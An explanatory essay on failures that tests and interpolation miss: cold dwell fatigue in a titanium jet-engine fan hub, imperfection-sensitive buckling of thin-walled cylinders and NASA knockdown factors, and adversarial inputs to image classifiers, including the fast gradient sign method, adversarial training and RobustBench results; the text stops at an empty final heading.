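The hub broke from cold dwell fatigue, which is damage from holding a high load at moderate temperature instead of releasing it immediately. Most metals stretch slowly under a constant load only when they are hot, but titanium alloys do so even at room temperature.

The grains in the hub's alloy, Ti-6-4 (titanium with about 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium), are mostly hexagonal crystals that are weaker in some directions than others. While the load is held, grains stressed in a weak direction keep deforming and pass some of their load to stiffer neighbours. The longer the hold, the more stress builds up in those neighbours, until one cracks. *Macroscopic analysis of time dependent plasticity in Ti alloys* (Xiong et al., 2022) describes computer models in which cracks start mostly at such mismatched pairs of grains.

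The effect is worse where many neighbouring grains share an orientation. Metallurgists call such a cluster a macro-zone, and it behaves somewhat like one very large grain. The crack in the hub began in a macro-zone about 1.75 mm wide and 1.63 mm deep. Most of its grains had their weakest planes for cracking at right angles to the hoop stress, the pull around the rim from the hub's rotation. The macro-zone's area was roughly five times the average Pratt & Whitney had seen. It scored 6.58 on the company's intensity scale, which combines the size of a cluster with how densely and closely its grains line up. Most macro-zones score below 1.

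Macro-zones are a normal result of forging titanium. They form when a factory works a cast ingot into a bar, and later forging breaks them up. Bigger fans need bigger bars, which may deform less on the way to their final shape, so large macro-zones are more likely.

### Why the certification tests missed it

Pratt & Whitney calculated the hub's certified life of 15,000 cycles with a method built from tests on over 600 specimens and 17 full components. Every specimen tested near the highest stress in the hub's critical areas survived more than 58,000 cycles. But BEA found that the calculation did not account for the length of time at high stress or the size of macro-zones.

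The life of a hub depends on at least four variables: stress, temperature, hold time and the worst macro-zone in the metal. The tests varied only stress and temperature. Testing more specimens at closer stress levels would have given a more precise life for short holds and ordinary macro-zones, but that life did not apply to this hub. Temperature scans like those that located the tape's glass transition would not have helped either, because they vary only temperature. Life may well shorten gradually as holds lengthen, with no sudden jump, but the hub's holds were so much longer than those in the tests that it could still fail early.

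The omission also undermined the choice of worst case, because a test at the highest stress covers lower stresses only if everything else is equal. Engineers had identified the hub's critical areas by stress, which was highest on the front face. The floor of the blade slot had a lower stress, but a larger volume of metal carried it, so that volume was more likely to contain a bad macro-zone. Stress in this hub peaked during climbs at cruising altitude, which last much longer than the two-minute hold common in dwell tests.

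The test specimens were so small that they were unlikely to include a macro-zone even by chance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one hub in ten contains a dangerous macro-zone and that each specimen has a thousandth of the hub's highly stressed volume. Then 600 specimens contain as much highly stressed metal as 0.6 of a hub, and the chance that any of them includes such a zone is about 6%. Before the search team found the fragment, engineers had cut up a sister hub from the same batch of titanium and found no unusual level of macro-zones.

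Engineers had known about cold dwell fatigue since 1972, when a fan disc failed on a Lockheed TriStar. It later broke compressor parts in General Electric engines, including one that failed in 1985 after 4,075 of its certified 15,000 cycles. All of these parts were made of other titanium alloys. Scientists, manufacturers and regulators considered Ti-6-4 insensitive, so the matrix left out hold time. They based this judgment partly on the alloy's chemistry and partly on its many hours in service without a known dwell failure. Long experience is a reasonable basis for leaving out a variable, but it covers only the sizes, loads and manufacturing methods of the parts that were in service.

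One manufacturer already had contrary evidence. After a component test in 2007, it studied dwell in Ti-6-4, and in 2010 it changed the load limits for its own parts. It did not formally tell regulators or industry groups, and European regulators learned of this work during the investigation. The investigators recommended more sharing of such findings, though they were not certain it would have changed practice across the industry.

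### What manufacturers and regulators changed

From August 2019, Engine Alliance required airlines to check the blade slots of these hubs every 330 cycles with eddy currents, which reveal cracks at or near the surface. The crack in the broken hub grew for 1,650 cycles, but it was below the surface for about 770 of them. That would have left roughly 880 cycles, or two or three inspections, to find it. In November 2019 the company added ultrasonic inspections, which can detect cracks inside the metal. By March 2020 nobody had found a crack in another hub.

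Each inspection requires mechanics to remove the fan blades, which risks the kind of tool damage investigators had first suspected. Engine Alliance therefore redesigned the ring that locks the blades in place to make it easier to remove.

The investigators asked the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, to make sure manufacturers control the risk of cold dwell fatigue in new parts, and to review parts already in service. In 2024 the FAA published *Cold Dwell Fatigue of Titanium Alloys*, which covers the history of the problem and the industry's view of it. In September 2025 it replaced its 1998 guidance on making titanium rotor parts.

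The most specific change is still a proposal. EASA's *Cold Dwell Fatigue in Titanium Rotor Critical Parts* (2026), open for comment until 10 July 2026, would add hold time to the analysis of every new engine's titanium rotors, whatever the alloy. By default, engineers would have to investigate any part of a rotor where, at temperatures below 200°C, the stress stays above 50% of the metal's typical yield stress (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) for at least two seconds.

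A manufacturer could instead set its own limits or use a model to predict dwell life. For both options, it would have to provide evidence from whole-component tests or fleet experience, and monitor the grain structure of the parts it produces. EASA considers tests on small specimens useful for finding trends but generally insufficient on their own, because they sample too little metal.

### Disagreements about predicting dwell life

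Estimates of how much a hold shortens fatigue life vary widely. *Recent developments in cold dwell fatigue of titanium alloys for aero-engine applications*, a review article, puts the reduction at a factor of ten or more. After the accident, Pratt & Whitney tested metal from hubs forged in the same way and measured a factor of 6.1 for a two-minute hold. Simulations for Engine Alliance suggest that a ten-minute hold increases the loss by 30% compared with two minutes, which would raise the measured 6.1 to about 8. Explaining the hub's early crack requires a factor of about 20, so the size of the macro-zone, or something else, has to account for the rest.

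Some researchers have found that life keeps falling as holds lengthen, while others have found that the effect levels off after 40 seconds. The effect largely disappears above about 200°C, but EASA warns that the greatest loss of life sometimes occurs above room temperature. Tests at the two ends of the temperature range could therefore miss the worst condition between them.

There is a similar gap in safe stress levels. Pratt & Whitney saw no dwell failures in specimens below 85% of the yield stress, yet the hub cracked at under 80%. EASA's 50% default is based on an industry survey of failures in rotor spin tests and in service, which involve much more metal than specimens do.

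Better models need measurements of the macro-zones in each part. Pratt & Whitney and its partners have predicted the lives of specimens to within a factor of two, but only after measuring the macro-zones in each one. Measuring them in a finished hub generally means cutting it up. Pilchak and Gram (2022) report progress towards estimating the orientation of macro-zones with eddy currents, but *Investigation of the Influence of Macrozones in Titanium Alloys* (2023) still describes the available methods as generally destructive. It also describes cold dwell fatigue as too poorly understood to include reliably in life predictions.

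Crack-growth calculations may also need correction. According to EASA, cracks grow faster inside a macro-zone than outside it, so values of C and m from ordinary metal would overestimate the life of a crack that starts in one. EASA also reports tiny pores, less than about 0.025 mm across, at most of the sites where dwell cracks have started in service and in rotor tests, so pores may be another variable that test matrices should include.

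## Thin-walled cylinders: a physical strength that tests could not interpolate

The engineers who certified the jet-engine hub left out a variable, the time it spends under load. Thin-walled cylinders such as rocket tanks posed a different problem. Their strength depends on errors in their shape, and errors smaller than the thickness of the wall could remove most of it. Strength varies continuously with the error, but so steeply near the perfect shape that no practical spacing of tests would be close enough to interpolate between them.

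### The strength of a perfect cylinder

When a press squeezes a thin metal tube from its ends, the wall at first only shortens. At a certain load the wall suddenly buckles, folding into waves, and the tube collapses, often at a stress the metal could easily withstand.

A wave in the wall meets two kinds of resistance. The wall resists bending, and resists it more when the waves are short. Because the wall is curved, a wave also has to squeeze or stretch it around the circumference, and this matters more when the waves are long. For waves that run around the tube like rings, the stress that can hold them in place is:

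σ = D·k²/t + E/(R²·k²), where D = E·t³ / (12(1 − ν²))

Here E is the stiffness of the metal, t the wall thickness, R the radius, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Poisson's ratio, ν, measures how much the metal bulges sideways when squeezed, and is about 0.3 for most metals. The stress is lowest at the wavelength where the two terms are equal, about 3.46·√(R·t), and there it comes to:

σ = E·t / (R·√(3(1 − ν²))) ≈ 0.605·E·t/R

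This is the classical buckling stress. For a hypothetical aluminium cylinder with a radius of 1 m, a wall 2 mm thick and a stiffness of 70,000 MPa, it is 0.605 × 70,000/500, or about 85 MPa, which corresponds to a load of about 108 tonnes. The waves would be about 15 cm long.

### Tests far below the theory

Aircraft designers began to use thin shells to carry loads in the late 1920s, and laboratories started crushing cylinders to check the formula. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), some cylinders buckled at only 10% of the theoretical load, which would be 11 tonnes for the invented cylinder. Results also varied widely when the same researcher tested nominally identical cylinders. Engineers needed design data, so most experiments from the mid-1930s to the late 1950s aimed to supply it, and few aimed to explain the gap between theory and tests.

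Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien found part of the explanation by calculating that a buckled cylinder can rest in several other shapes at loads well below the classical one. A small imperfection can therefore tip the wall into one of them early. In 1950 Donnell and Wan added shape imperfections to the calculation and found that the peak load fell as the imperfections grew. Very uneven cylinders had no peak, and the load kept rising as they shortened.

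### Koiter's explanation

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had already worked out a general theory in his 1945 doctoral thesis. Hutchinson (2010), in *Knockdown factors for buckling of cylindrical and spherical shells*, credits him with finding that cylinders are extremely sensitive because many wave patterns, or buckling modes, appear at the same stress and interact.

The ring-shaped waves are only one of these modes. Let k₁ measure how closely the waves are packed along the cylinder and k₂ how closely they are packed around it, both relative to the spacing of the rings, so the rings have k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. Every mode with k₁² − k₁ + k₂² = 0 has the same classical stress. The mode with k₁ = k₂ = ½, for example, is a chequerboard of inward dents and outward bulges, with waves twice as long as those of the rings.

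Suppose manufacturing leaves faint rings in the cylinder's wall, which deepen under load. Where the wall bows inward, the metal is under extra compression around the circumference, and where it bows outward, it is under extra tension. The bands under extra compression buckle more easily into waves around the tube. The chequerboard pattern fits these bands exactly, because its deepest dents fall where the compression is greatest and the lines that do not move fall where the tension is greatest. The cylinder therefore collapses into this pattern before the stress reaches the classical value.

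In 1963 Koiter gave a formula for this case, which NASA reproduces:

γ = 1 + α·ε − √(α·ε·(2 + α·ε)), where α = ¾·√(3(1 − ν²)) ≈ 1.24

Here ε is the height of the ripple divided by the wall thickness, and γ is the buckling stress as a fraction of the classical value. For a ripple one tenth as high as the wall is thick, α·ε is 0.124, so γ = 1.124 − √(0.124 × 2.124) = 1.124 − 0.513 = 0.61, a 39% loss of strength. In the invented cylinder, which is 2 m across, a ripple 0.2 mm high reduces the buckling load from 108 tonnes to 66.

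The formula also accounts for much of the scatter. Two cylinders with 2 mm walls and ripples of 0.04 mm and 0.4 mm would look the same and have the same dimensions on the drawing, but the first would buckle at 80% of the classical load and the second at 50%. Ring-shaped ripples of this wavelength are close to a worst case. Hutchinson reports that, when errors are small, these ripples weaken a cylinder more than any competing error of the same height, so real dents and ovalities of that height usually weaken it less.

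### Continuous but infinitely steep

The table applies Koiter's formula to errors of different sizes. The last column is the loss of strength divided by the error, and the Lipschitz constant L must be at least as large as every value in that column.

| Error (share of wall thickness) | Remaining strength | Loss ÷ error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.4% | 156 |
| 0.001 | 95.1% | 49 |
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 14.6 |
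| 0.1 | 61.1% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 34.6% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 23.6% | 0.8 |

A cylinder's strength is continuous at the perfect shape, because the loss of strength falls to zero as the error in shape does. But the loss falls so slowly that keeping it under 1% would require a ripple smaller than about 1/25,000 of the wall thickness, or about 0.00008 mm in a 2 mm wall.

The ratio in the last column, however, has no upper limit. For very small errors the loss is about √(2·α·ε), or 1.57·√ε, so the ratio is about 1.57/√ε and grows tenfold each time the error shrinks a hundredfold. Because no finite L is large enough for a range of errors that includes zero, the bound L · h/2 from the bracket example can't be used there.

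Straight-line interpolation also fails, and it errs on the unsafe side. Suppose engineers knew the strength of a perfect cylinder and of one with an error of half the wall thickness. A straight line between those two strengths, 100% and 34.6%, predicts 87% for an error of one tenth of the wall thickness, but the formula gives 61%. The line lies above the strength curve because the curve drops immediately and then flattens, unlike the compression curve of the carbon-fibre tape.

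A weaker bound holds. If the errors of two cylinders differ by d, as a share of the wall thickness, their strengths differ by at most 1.57·√d. To predict a cylinder's strength from the nearest test to within 5 percentage points, engineers would need the two cylinders' errors to match to about 0.001 of the wall thickness, or 0.002 mm in the invented wall. The errors would have to match in shape as well as height.

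The problem is milder away from the perfect shape. For errors of 0.1 or more, L is about 1.5, so a change of 0.1 in the error moves the strength by at most 15 points. Strength also falls steadily as an error of a given shape grows, so a test on the largest acceptable ripple covers every smaller ripple of that shape.

### NASA's knockdown factor

In practice engineers assumed a bad cylinder. A knockdown factor is a number below one that multiplies a theoretical strength to allow for real imperfections. NASA published its recommended factors for cylinders in 1965, in a design guide known as SP-8007, and revised the guide in 1968 and 2020. For a plain cylinder under end load the factor is:

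γ = 1 − 0.901·(1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(R/t)/16

At R/t = 500, φ is 1.40 and γ is 0.32, so a designer may count on 35 of the invented cylinder's 108 tonnes. At R/t = 1,000, γ is 0.22. The factor falls as walls get thinner, partly because a dent of a given depth is a larger fraction of a thinner wall. In Koiter's formula, a γ of 0.32 corresponds to a ripple 0.58 wall thicknesses high, and 0.22 to one slightly higher than the wall thickness.

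The data come mostly from about 200 compression tests on aluminium, steel and Mylar cylinders, run between 1928 and 1960. NASA calls the curve a good lower bound for most of the data, but unlike a B-basis value, it doesn't come with a stated share of cylinders that should exceed it, or a stated confidence. The formula applies only below R/t = 1,500, and Hutchinson thinks the knockdown factors of thinner shells may be lower still.

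Engineers can interpolate along this curve, although they could not interpolate between individual cylinders, because the lower edge of the scatter changes gradually with R/t. Linear interpolation between the factors at R/t values of 500 and 1,000 gives 0.273 at 750, and the formula gives 0.262, a difference of 4%.

A low factor makes cylinders heavier. The load a cylinder can carry is proportional to γ·t², so raising the factor from 0.32 to 0.65 would allow a wall about 30% thinner if nothing else changed. NASA now considers the old factors too conservative for many modern structures, because factories make better cylinders than they did at the time of the tests. In precise modern tests, cylinders often carry 70% to 90% of the classical load. Ribs on the wall also help, and the lowest result in a review of tests on ribbed cylinders was 65% of the classical load.

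Almroth and colleagues proposed a compromise in 1970 that engineers used on the Space Shuttle's External Tank. The designer starts with a plain cylinder of comparable proportions and uses Koiter's formula to find the ripple that would explain that cylinder's knockdown factor, then puts the same ripple into a calculation for the actual structure. The ripple weakens a ribbed wall less than a plain one, so the ribbed wall's factor is higher.

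### Full-scale tests and measured shapes

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center set up the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor project in 2007 to replace the old factors for launch vehicles. Its engineers tested eight ribbed aluminium-lithium cylinders 2.4 m across and two that were 8.4 m across. *Test and Analysis of Full-Scale 27.5-Foot-Diameter Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders* (Lovejoy, Hilburger and Gardner) describes the two large ones. Each consisted of eight curved panels from the External Tank programme, welded into a cylinder about 6 m long, and stood in a stack of test equipment nearly 21 m tall.

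Engineers loaded the first large cylinder from its ends, with a little internal pressure, until it buckled. They loaded the second in combined compression and bending. Before the final runs, they applied 16 milder load cases to one cylinder and 17 to the other, so they could compare the measured strains and displacements with a computer model without destroying the cylinders. Technicians filled gaps between the cylinder and the rig with thin shims, because an uneven load has much the same effect as an error in the cylinder's shape.

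Hilburger, Lindell and colleagues also measured the errors in the cylinders' shape. For *Test and Analysis of Buckling-Critical Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders*, they fixed the smaller cylinders in steel end rings and scanned their outer surfaces with projected light. A typical cylinder had inward dents of about 2.5 mm along its three welds. Its skin was only 2.3 mm thick, though its ribs made it behave roughly like a plain wall 7 mm thick. The engineers then moved each point of their computer model to the measured radius, so that the model had the same dents as the cylinder.

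Models that assumed the nominal shape and material reproduced the general behaviour of the large cylinders, but some details disagreed with the tests. Lovejoy and colleagues found that two things could significantly affect the predicted buckling: small buckles in the skin between ribs, and stresses left over from manufacture, when welders pulled panels with a radius of 4.27 m in to 4.20 m. For the smaller cylinders, Hilburger and colleagues attributed the differences to variations in the ribs and skin, the measured shape, and assumptions about how the rig held and loaded the ends. Refining the models improved the agreement considerably. Agreement reached after a test is weaker evidence than a prediction made before it, so a more useful check is whether the refined models also predict how the next cylinder behaves.

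Measurements of existing cylinders help engineers design new ones because a manufacturing process tends to leave the same errors each time. A cylinder made of eight welded panels usually has eight inward dents around its circumference, along with a slight ovalness and some shorter waves. In one NASA example, a tank section 8.4 m in diameter had dents about 23 mm deep at the welds, in skin 2.3 mm thick. Engineers call such a pattern an imperfection signature. A designer can put the expected signature into a model at the start of a project, then replace it with a scan once the first cylinder is built.

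The single knockdown factor then splits into several. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classical formula gives a load of 100 for a tank. A detailed model with ribs and welds but a perfect shape gives 90, a factor of 0.90. Adding the expected dents lowers this to 72, a factor of 0.80, and adding uneven loading lowers it to 70, a factor of 0.97. A designer who has only the classical formula multiplies its result by all three factors, or 0.70. One who has the detailed model of the perfect shape multiplies its result by the last two, or 0.78, and one whose model includes a scan of the finished cylinder multiplies by only 0.97.

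The factors rise because they no longer have to cover every poorly made cylinder of the 1930s, but they apply only to designs and manufacturing methods like those the engineers analysed. NASA recommends that a model predict the buckling loads of its validation tests to within 10%, and that any calculation used in place of a test include either measured errors or the worst ones expected. Engineers checked a model of this kind for the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters against a full-scale test. The model saved weight and allowed the shuttle to stand on the pad in stronger winds.

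### Optimising until modes coincide

The structural engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned in the 1970s that optimisation can create this kind of sensitivity in structures that did not have it. Suppose a ribbed panel can buckle in two ways. The whole panel can bow at a load of 90, or the skin between the ribs can wrinkle at 140. A designer who wants more strength for the same weight moves metal from the skin to the ribs until both kinds of buckling happen at 110. On paper this is the best design, since any further change lowers one of the two loads.

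But the two modes now interact. When the panel bows slightly, it compresses the skin more on one side, and the skin wrinkles early. Wrinkled skin is less stiff, so the panel bows further. A small error in shape starts both, and the real panel may buckle at 80, lower than the original design would have with the same error. (These numbers are invented too.) In the original design, the gap between 90 and 140 kept the modes from reinforcing each other.

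The plain cylinder reaches this condition without any optimisation, because its geometry makes many modes coincide. Separating them reduces the sensitivity. Hutchinson calculated the effect of internal pressure, which stretches the cylinder around its circumference, while the ends are under load. The classical stress does not change, but only the ring-shaped mode still appears at that stress. The other modes need more stress, so the knockdown factor rises.

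He found nearly the same effect in spherical shells, which have had some testing. For a sphere under external pressure, engineers commonly use a factor of about 0.2. In 1963 Yao tested seven spherical segments under loads that stretched the wall in one direction and compressed it equally in the other. They buckled at 0.38 to 0.67 of the theoretical load. The lowest two results were just above Hutchinson's prediction, though seven shells is a small sample.

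Composite cylinders give some support to the warning about optimisation. NASA cites work by Khot and Venkayya in which optimising the stack of fibre directions raised the theoretical buckling load but also made the cylinders more sensitive to imperfections. It notes that designers can instead choose a stack that raises the load and reduces the sensitivity. However, a designer who optimises only for a perfect cylinder cannot tell whether the chosen stack has made it more sensitive to imperfections.

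### Ship steel and cliff edges

A cylinder's curve is steepest at zero error, which is what every factory aims for. Other abrupt changes happen at a temperature or water level that engineers can avoid. For example, they keep composites below their glass transition temperature.

Ship steel is the best-known example. During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships with welded rather than riveted hulls. Many of the hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two, mostly in cold conditions. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel became brittle in the cold. Warm steel stretches before it tears, which absorbs energy and can stop a crack. Below a certain temperature range it snaps, and in a welded hull a crack could run from plate to plate without meeting a riveted joint.

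Strength tests would not have revealed this, because steel generally gets stronger as it cools, even as its toughness drops. Engineers measure toughness by breaking a small notched bar with a swinging pendulum and recording the energy the bar absorbs. Repeating the test at several temperatures shows where toughness drops steeply. Engineers then choose steel that is still tough at the lowest temperature expected in service.

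The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements for the design of nuclear power plants use the term "cliff edge effect" for such changes. They define it as severely abnormal plant behaviour caused by an abrupt transition from one state to another after a small deviation in a plant parameter. For example, water 10 cm below the top of a flood wall does no harm, but water 10 cm above it may disable every generator behind the wall. Tests or calculations at lower water levels would show no gradual loss of power that an engineer could extrapolate.

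IAEA (2016) describes how the agency revised these requirements in response to the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami in 2011 cut off the power that cooled the reactors. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists, among the lessons of that accident, the need for margins against natural hazards more severe than those the designers had selected, and for margins large enough to avoid cliff edge effects. Under the requirements, equipment that forms the last barrier against a large or early release of radioactive material must have a margin even when the hazard exceeds the one in the design. Engineers can work out that margin for a flood wall from the heights of the wall and the generators, without flooding the plant.

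## An image classifier that fails next to an input it passed

A shallow ripple can halve the strength of a metal cylinder, and a change too faint to see can make an image classifier give a wrong output. Engineers know roughly which ripples are worst and can scan the cylinder wall for them. In a classifier, the change that causes the error differs from picture to picture, and random tests around a picture almost never find it, though a short calculation finds it easily. An input altered slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output is called an adversarial input.

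### The assumption that near-identical images get the same answer

By 2013 deep networks were the best image classifiers available, and researchers wanted to know how they could recognise an object from an angle that no training picture had shown, since pictures of an object from different angles have very different pixel values. Recognising a picture almost identical to a training picture did not seem to need explaining. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the underlying assumption that, within some small distance of each training image, the network gives the correct class a high probability. An engineer who trusts a bracket at 49 °C because it passed at 50 °C assumes much the same.

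To test the assumption they turned training around. Training leaves the pictures alone and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer is from the desired one. Szegedy and colleagues left the weights alone and adjusted the picture. For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum instead:

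c · (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

The loss shrinks as the network gets closer to answering l, while the other term grows as the picture moves away from the original. The search program calculates how each pixel affects the sum, changes all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats. If c is too large, the picture hardly changes and may keep its label, and if c is too small, the picture changes more than necessary. The researchers therefore repeated the search with different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label.

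"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes finding, for every image tried and every network studied, a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. One of the networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Across 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In the printed examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

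Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a difference. The limits for the eight layers run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside some normalising steps between layers. They point out that a small upper limit would rule out adversarial inputs, but a large one does not prove that they exist. A limit of 790,000 is too large to rule out any adversarial inputs of practical interest.

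In one of the smaller networks that read handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Noise of 1.0 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got about half of them right. A tester who checked this network with random noise would have concluded that it had a comfortable margin.

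The altered images often fooled other networks too. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained networks of the same design on each half. Adversarial digits built for one network raised the other's error rate to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. The weakness therefore doesn't come only from chance in one training run. Attackers can build images on their own network and use them against someone else's. An engineer who installs two separately trained networks as a cross-check can't multiply their failure rates, because both may fail on the same image, just as two inspections of an awkward corner may both miss the same crack.

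Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals, so almost any picture has one close to it. They said they did not really understand how often such inputs occur.

### How tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the weighted sum, an ordinary part of any network, causes these failures.

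Consider one unit that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Let an opponent change every input by at most ε. To push the sum up as far as possible, he raises each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the sum the same way:

largest shift = ε · Σ|w|

Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For a colour picture with 150,528 numbers, weights with an average size of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. No number in the picture has changed by more than one step of brightness, the smallest difference the image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a sensible classifier has no reason to respond to differences that small.

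Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by one step. Most of the pushes cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of √150,528, which is about 388. (This assumes that all the weights are the same size. If they follow a bell curve around zero, the factor is about 310.)

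With a factor that large, random tests around this picture would show only passes, however many a laboratory ran. Suppose the answer changes when the sum moves by 1. The opponent can do this by changing each number by about a sixth of a brightness step. A random change of a full step per number would have to move the sum 66 times as far as it typically does, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^900. With three variables instead of 150,528, the factor is 1.7, so someone testing brackets can mostly ignore the difference between a random change and a worst-case one.

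Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the layers of a deep network behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, even though the network isn't a single sum. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every input number, using the same procedure that training uses for the weights. This takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The method then moves each number by ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

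On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this made a network with an unusual activation function called maxout misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change that large is visible, but people still read the digits easily. Networks with no hidden layers did even worse. A linear model that misclassified 1.6% of the original 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of the altered ones. This counts against the idea that adversarial inputs come from peculiarities of deep networks.

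The linear account is incomplete because the usual kind of network consists of many flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every crease along a line between two inputs. In its experiments, the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and lines in the directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed that a network is linear over this distance, and these results show that it is not. The adding-up argument may still hold in a weaker form, because small changes can accumulate if the slopes of neighbouring pieces point in roughly similar directions. The success of the one-step method suggests that they often do.

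### Training on the failures

Adversarial training tries to remove these failures by training on them. For each batch of pictures, the training program uses the current weights to build adversarial versions, then adjusts the weights to classify those correctly as well. It has to build new versions throughout training because each adjustment changes which altered pictures the network gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues counted the original and altered pictures equally in training, and their digit network's error rate on adversarial inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the new network misclassified an adversarial input, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

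They also tried training on inputs with random noise of the same size added. The error rates on adversarial inputs were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, about the same as without the noise. Random changes nearly cancel in a weighted sum, so a network that trains on them learns little about changes whose effects add up.

Later versions replace the single step with a search of several smaller steps, which finds worse inputs and costs several times as much computing. Researchers compare the results on RobustBench, a public set of tables. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after attackers have altered each one as harmfully as they can within a fixed limit. The standard attack, AutoAttack, is a battery of four search methods. These were the leading networks as the tables stood in spring 2026:

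| Images | Date | Largest change per number | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Passed images with a failing neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 April | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3 April | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 22 May | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

The last column is the difference between the two accuracies divided by the first. The CIFAR-100 row comes from a separate RobustBench table, and the ImageNet figures come from *RobustBench*, the maintainers' guide to the project, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

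Networks given ordinary training classify 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but both figures fall to zero under attack. Adversarial training has therefore achieved a great deal. An influential method published in 2018 scores 44.04% under attack on CIFAR-10, and the best result is now higher. Progress seems to have slowed, however. The leading CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

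These figures can only overstate robustness, since a better attack may find failures that earlier ones missed. A network called MeanSparse survives AutoAttack on 75.28% of CIFAR-10 pictures, which would put it first, but a specially adapted attack lowers that to 73.10%. Another entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. Five proposed defences near the bottom of the table have a robust accuracy below 8%, one of them exactly zero. Croce and colleagues now accept only defences that have usable slopes, no randomness and no internal search, because other defences often just make the attacker's calculation harder. This makes the ranking more reliable, but a robust accuracy of 73.71% still means only that four search methods found no bad neighbour for that share of the pictures, though some may exist.

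Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is a real loss for users whose pictures nobody tampers with. The size of the drop depends on the comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader trails the ordinary network in its own table by only 1.1 points, but that ordinary network is far from the best available. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On average, they were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary networks. About half of the 186 had no published figure for the exact design, so Bunzel used a close relative, although all the ImageNet matches are exact.

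### How many weights a smooth network needs

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a network needs far more weights to fit its training data both closely and smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant L, than it needs just to fit the data.

Suppose there are n training pictures, each made of d numbers and scaled so that a typical picture has length 1, and the labels include some randomness that no rule could predict. In high dimensions, a function with a small L has nearly the same value on almost every picture, for the same reason that random changes to a weighted sum cancel out. The chance that its value on one picture differs from its average by a fixed amount is roughly e^(−d/L²). To match the random part of the labels, the function must differ from its average on most of the n pictures, and the chance that a given function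 does so is roughly e^(−nd/L²).

A network with p weights can represent very roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. At least one of them has to fit, so p can't be much smaller than nd/L². Rearranged, this is:

L ≥ about √(nd/p)

About n weights are enough to fit the labels. With p = n and d = 150,528, the formula gives L ≥ 388, ignoring constants. Lowering L to about 1 requires p = nd, or d times as many weights. For the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures, nd is about 190 billion. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has about 25 million weights, so the formula gives L ≥ 87 or so.

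These numbers are rough because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes inputs that are spread out evenly in a technical sense. Real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the effective d is smaller, perhaps much smaller. The size the theorem gives is also necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary training doesn't make a huge network smooth, because it doesn't optimize for smoothness.

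Larger networks do better in the RobustBench tables with the same method. One 2020 method reaches 62.76% on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer network and 65.87% with a larger 70-layer one. This fits the theorem but is only weak evidence for it, because larger networks tend to do better at most tasks.

### A certificate from noisy votes

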